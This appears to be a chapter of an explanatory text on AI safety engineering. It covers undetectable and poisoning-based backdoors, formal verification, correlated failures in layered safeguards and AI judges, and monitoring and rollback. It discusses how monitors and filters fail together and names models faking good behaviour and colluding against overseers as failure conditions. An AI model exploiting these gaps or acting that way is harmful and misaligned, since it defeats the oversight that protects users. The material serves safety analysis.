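The theorem shows that someone with a secret can build a network whose flaw no efficient inspector can detect, but not that honest training produces such flaws. For a given key *k* and an honest random *g*ᵢ, the chance that *g*ᵢ · *k* falls within 0.05 of the required value is roughly one in ten. The chance that this happens for all of 1,000 such *g*ᵢ is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Natural adversarial examples also differ from planted ones in that anyone may find and use them, while using a planted one requires the key.

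*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that ordinary training would hide a flaw this well. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model then has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this.

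This helps only a defender who already has examples of triggers, which an inspector who doesn't know that a backdoor exists won't have. Natural flaws probably lack cryptographic protection, but they can still be hard to find because they are rare or because nobody knows what to look for.

### Proofs about every input in a region

The bank might be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. Two inputs that are much closer together than a chosen distance, σ, then get nearly the same result, so a very small change can't turn refusal into approval. But a larger σ makes the network less accurate, and a company that knows σ can plant a backdoor that uses bigger changes.

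*Formal verification* also gives guarantees about a whole region of inputs, by proving that a network has a stated property for every input in it. The dog classifier described earlier shows how. It has 10,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and it gave one photograph a score of 1.5, where anything above zero means a dog. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the score can fall by at most

10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε

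The classifier therefore still reports a dog for every possible change with ε below 0.015. The calculation covers infinitely many pictures without anyone having to test them. The guarantee does not cover the attack described earlier, which changed every pixel by 0.02.

Networks with several layers are harder to verify. A verifier can calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could take and pass these limits on to the next layer, but the limits soon become too wide. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for anything from −1 to 1, so it may fail to prove a property that is true.

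A verifier can get an exact answer by treating each ReLU unit as two cases, one where it passes its input on and one where it outputs zero. With 20 units there are about a million combinations of cases, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can skip many of these because some units stay in the same case throughout a small region of inputs. Still, exact proofs are practical mainly for fairly small networks and narrow properties. For example, a verifier might prove that small changes to a picture never alter its label, or that a controller with a few inputs never gives a certain command when those inputs are within a stated range. A chatbot with billions of weights and prompts of any length is far beyond the reach of exact proof.

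A correct proof also protects against a planted backdoor, since no valid proof can show that a network is safe in a region where it isn't. But the theorem about hidden backdoors limits what an efficient verifier can prove. If such a verifier could certify honestly trained networks of the type in that theorem against changes as large as the backdoor needs, it could tell them apart from the backdoored ones, which it would have to reject. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient method can tell them apart, so the verifier must almost always fail to certify the honestly trained networks too.

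Someone also has to define the property and the region before starting the proof. An engineer can specify "every picture within 0.01 of this one", but nobody has a formula for every picture of a stop sign in snow, and a proof about small changes to a clear sign would not cover a snowy one. With a language model, an engineer can require the probability of a particular sentence to stay below some limit. She can't write such a requirement for deception, because a model can deceive someone in countless different words, and whether a sentence deceives depends on what is true and what the reader already believes.

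## Do layered safeguards work when the layers are learned models?

Neither testing nor inspection can show that a language model has no dangerous flaws, so developers add safeguards. One filter may check the user's prompt, another the model's answer, and a monitor may look for signs of misuse across many conversations. Many of these safeguards are neural networks too, and nobody can list their flaws either. They can still protect people as long as they rarely fail on the same inputs.

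The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, calls this strategy *defence in depth*. Its example is a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and monitors. The report claims only that the strategy "may be needed" to prevent certain harms, because no single safeguard works reliably in every context. Attackers were succeeding less often than before, but still at a high rate.

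An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the previous edition, illustrates layered safeguards with a Swiss cheese diagram, whose layers are applied during training, at deployment and after release. According to its caption, several layers can compensate for flaws in any one of them. How well they compensate depends on where the flaws are.

### Holes as sets of inputs

One can define a hole in software without knowing its cause. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) describes a program by the set *F* of inputs on which it gives a wrong output. If *F* is the hole in a layer, a hazard gets past two layers only when the input is in both layers' sets.

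Suppose a car's camera misses people with bicycles at dusk and its radar misses people who are standing still. The car then misses only people who stand still with a bicycle at dusk. The engineers benefit from this even if they know about neither weakness. They still need to know how large the overlap is, and they can't work that out from the separate failure rates. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 100, the two together could miss anywhere from none to one in 100. The usual estimate of one in 10,000 comes from multiplying the two rates, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

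### Why separate teams fail together

Engineers have tried to get independent failures through *N-version programming*, in which *N* teams separately write a program from the same specification. The finished system takes a majority vote among their programs. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how often such programs would fail together.

Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly developed version fails on input *x*. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both of their programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

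*P*(both fail) = *E*[θ²]

The variance of θ is defined as Var(θ) = *E*[θ²] − *E*[θ]², so

*P*(both fail) = *E*[θ]² + Var(θ)

A single version fails with probability *E*[θ], so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability *E*[θ]². That prediction is too low by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. Versions written by two teams that never communicate will therefore tend to fail together, because both teams find the same inputs hard.

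Suppose that half of all possible versions fail on a difficult 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Independence predicts that two versions fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is a hundred times higher. If a hazard gets through only when every layer fails, more layers help much less than one would expect:

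| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 800 |
| 4 | 1 in 1.6 billion | 1 in 1,600 |

Each new layer only halves the risk, because it always works on inputs that were already safe but works only half the time on difficult ones. These figures are averages over ordinary use. An attacker who knew the difficult inputs could use only those, and would get past a typical pair of layers about one time in four.

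Voting can even increase failures. If 60% of versions fail on some input, a majority of three random versions fails on it about 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, in which at most a tenth of versions fail on any input and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A vote among five versions then reduced failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would be enough with independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these distributions because nobody had measured θ for real programs.

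### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption on real code in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program.

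Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times, and three or more would have failed together less than once. In fact, three or more failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed.

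About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the points is either 180 degrees or zero. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One program failed on 231 inputs for this reason, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs. But programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but only eight inputs caused more than one of them to fail.

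Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result holds for other software, because the programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and everyone solved the same problem. Supporters of N-version programming still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concludes that a system with several versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, but it doesn't reject the method. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that critical systems need.

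### Do language models make the same mistakes?

N-version programming was always expensive, but language models now write code cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again. Developers also use one model to check another. Both practices work best if different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with the answers that models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

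| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. A Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

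These percentages leave out every question that only one model got wrong, so they are not the chance that two models fail together. Some of the agreement could also be harmless, because when a question's official answer is wrong, the best models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

Shared wrong answers matter most when one model judges another. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and the judge would have got 60 of them wrong too. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 60, the judge accepts 36 wrong answers as correct. If each chose at random among three wrong answers, the judge would accept about 20. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Developers who use similar models as safeguards and as judges may therefore miss the same failure both in use and when they measure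 how well the safeguard works.

### Safety methods with shared failure conditions

Layers can also share weaknesses because they depend on the same assumptions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, begin with ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together one time in 10 billion. If the failures always coincide, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than using a single method.

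They then asked which conditions might defeat seven real methods of making AI systems safe. Three of these methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. Developers can reward answers that people rate highly, reward answers that another AI rates highly, or train a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one. In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. *Representation engineering* finds and alters directions in a model's activations, much as OpenAI's researchers did with the toxic persona. Dung and Mai judged these five as follows:

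| Could the method fail if… | Human ratings | AI ratings, or a weaker model | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities grow very far or very suddenly? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| models learn early to fake good behaviour? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems work together against their overseers? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| the conditions for emergent misalignment arise? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
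| checking a task is not much easier than doing it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| good behaviour in training generalises dangerously? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this analysis, a company would gain little by combining human ratings with AI ratings, because every condition that defeats the human ratings could also defeat the AI ratings. Debate and representation engineering would complement each other well, because dangerous generalisation is the only one of these conditions that could defeat both. However, as far as Dung and Mai knew, nobody had yet built debate into a leading model.

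The table rests on argument rather than measurement, and the paper describes it as highly exploratory. It covers only ways of building and training a model, not monitors or filters. The paper's text and table also disagree in at least one place. The text warns that *iterated amplification*, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, is open to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as vulnerable to neither. The table's yes-or-no entries also don't show how much the failures overlap. Two methods that could both fail under the same condition might still fail on different inputs.

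### Making layers different

One can reply that developers don't have to choose layers at random from a population of similar ones. If layers *A* and *B* are of different kinds, each has its own function, θ_A or θ_B, and the same calculation gives

*P*(both fail) = *E*[θ_A] × *E*[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both layers. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the layers then fail together less often than independence predicts. In the earlier example, the two layers would never fail together if no input were difficult for both.

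Layers that differ superficially often still share flaws. Knight and Leveson took programs from two universities, yet every shared fault in their early analysis involved programs from both. Ring attacks beat Go programs built on two different kinds of network, and Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is the self-play training that both had in common. Buying a filter from another company may therefore help little if that company trains it on similar data in a similar way. Knight and Leveson recommended copying hardware designers, who look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them.

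Repairs can also make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If developers repair two filters with the same set of failed prompts, both may keep the flaws that the set missed. Separate test data would help. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends having a separate team verify the system and collect its own data.

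Fixed rules and permissions differ more sharply from a learned filter because they don't have to recognise a dangerous input. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early ended that attack, but didn't stop the one that uses rings. If an AI agent has no permission to delete files, no prompt can make it delete them, as long as the surrounding software enforces the permission correctly. *Sandboxing* extends this idea by limiting an agent's access to the internet or to other parts of a computer. But developers can't restrict an action that the agent needs for its job, and permissions don't help when the answer itself is harmful.

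A human reviewer's failures can depend on the model's failures, even though people and neural networks are very different. People tend to trust automated systems more than they should, which researchers call *automation bias*. A reviewer who relaxes when the model sounds confident will tend to miss its confident mistakes. Reviewers also can't read every answer from a chatbot with millions of users.

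All this makes it sensible to vary the layers deliberately, but the evidence for doing so is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. Unlike safety frameworks in aviation and nuclear power, those of AI companies typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Without such a limit and a measurement of how much the layers' failures overlap, nobody can calculate whether one more filter is enough.

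### Restricting where the system works

Developers can also reduce the harm from flaws they have never found by limiting when and where people use a system. The pedestrian detector in the earlier example missed everyone who pushed a bicycle at dusk, and such scenes made up 8 in 10,000. Suppose that the manufacturer, unaware of this flaw, forbids the car to drive itself at dusk, and a light sensor recognises dusk 99% of the time. The dangerous scenes would then fall to 8 in a million.

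This assumes that the sensor's mistakes are unrelated to bicycles, and more generally that the system can tell when it is outside its operating domain. The National Academies warn that a detector for this may itself rely on machine learning and make errors. Engineers train it on examples from outside the domain and have to accept some false alarms to catch nearly every real departure.

New things can also turn up inside the operating domain, such as a kind of vehicle that didn't exist during training. A *novelty detector* compares each input with what the network has learned, but networks tend to learn only the features they need for their task. If a network learned to tell cars from lorries mainly by size, it might mistake a fallen tree for a car. Engineers can test a novelty detector on unfamiliar objects they already have, but the result applies to future surprises only if those objects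 are representative. The National Academies point out that nobody can check whether they are before deployment.

If a network's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, a system can respond to low confidence without identifying the cause. A car that can't recognise an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again from closer range. This doesn't help when the network is wrong but its confidence is high.

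### Watching, releasing slowly and going back

Monitoring a model in use can reveal failures that no test was designed to find. Companies can monitor a language model's inputs, outputs, internal activations and written reasoning, and then block an answer, alert a person or shut the system down. This works only if the monitor recognises the failure and somebody can act before it does serious harm. The International AI Safety Report adds that a monitor can become unreliable if developers train a system on the monitor's scores. Such training removes the failures that the monitor detects but may leave others.

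The National Academies want monitoring to be part of a continuous loop in which engineers detect something new, collect data about it and retrain the system. This works best when a few repairs prevent most future failures, which was not the case for the earlier system with 100,000 rare flaws.

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a system to progressively larger groups. Suppose the system fails seriously once in 100,000 uses. A trial of 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but a next stage of a million uses would produce about ten failures. If the developer notices them and stops the release, it avoids the roughly 1,000 failures that would have followed in 100 million uses. This works only if early users resemble later ones and somebody recognises what went wrong.

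Fast rollback limits how long a failure lasts. It requires an earlier version that is safe enough to return to, and it can't undo harm already done. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and one in a million does serious harm, there will be about 300 such cases if the company takes three days to withdraw it.

Rollback also requires control over every copy. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix it for all users at once, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Those people can also run the model without the company's filters and monitors, and retrain it to remove its refusals. Any lasting protection then has to come from the weights. According to the International AI Safety Report, removing harmful material before training can prevent such retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities.
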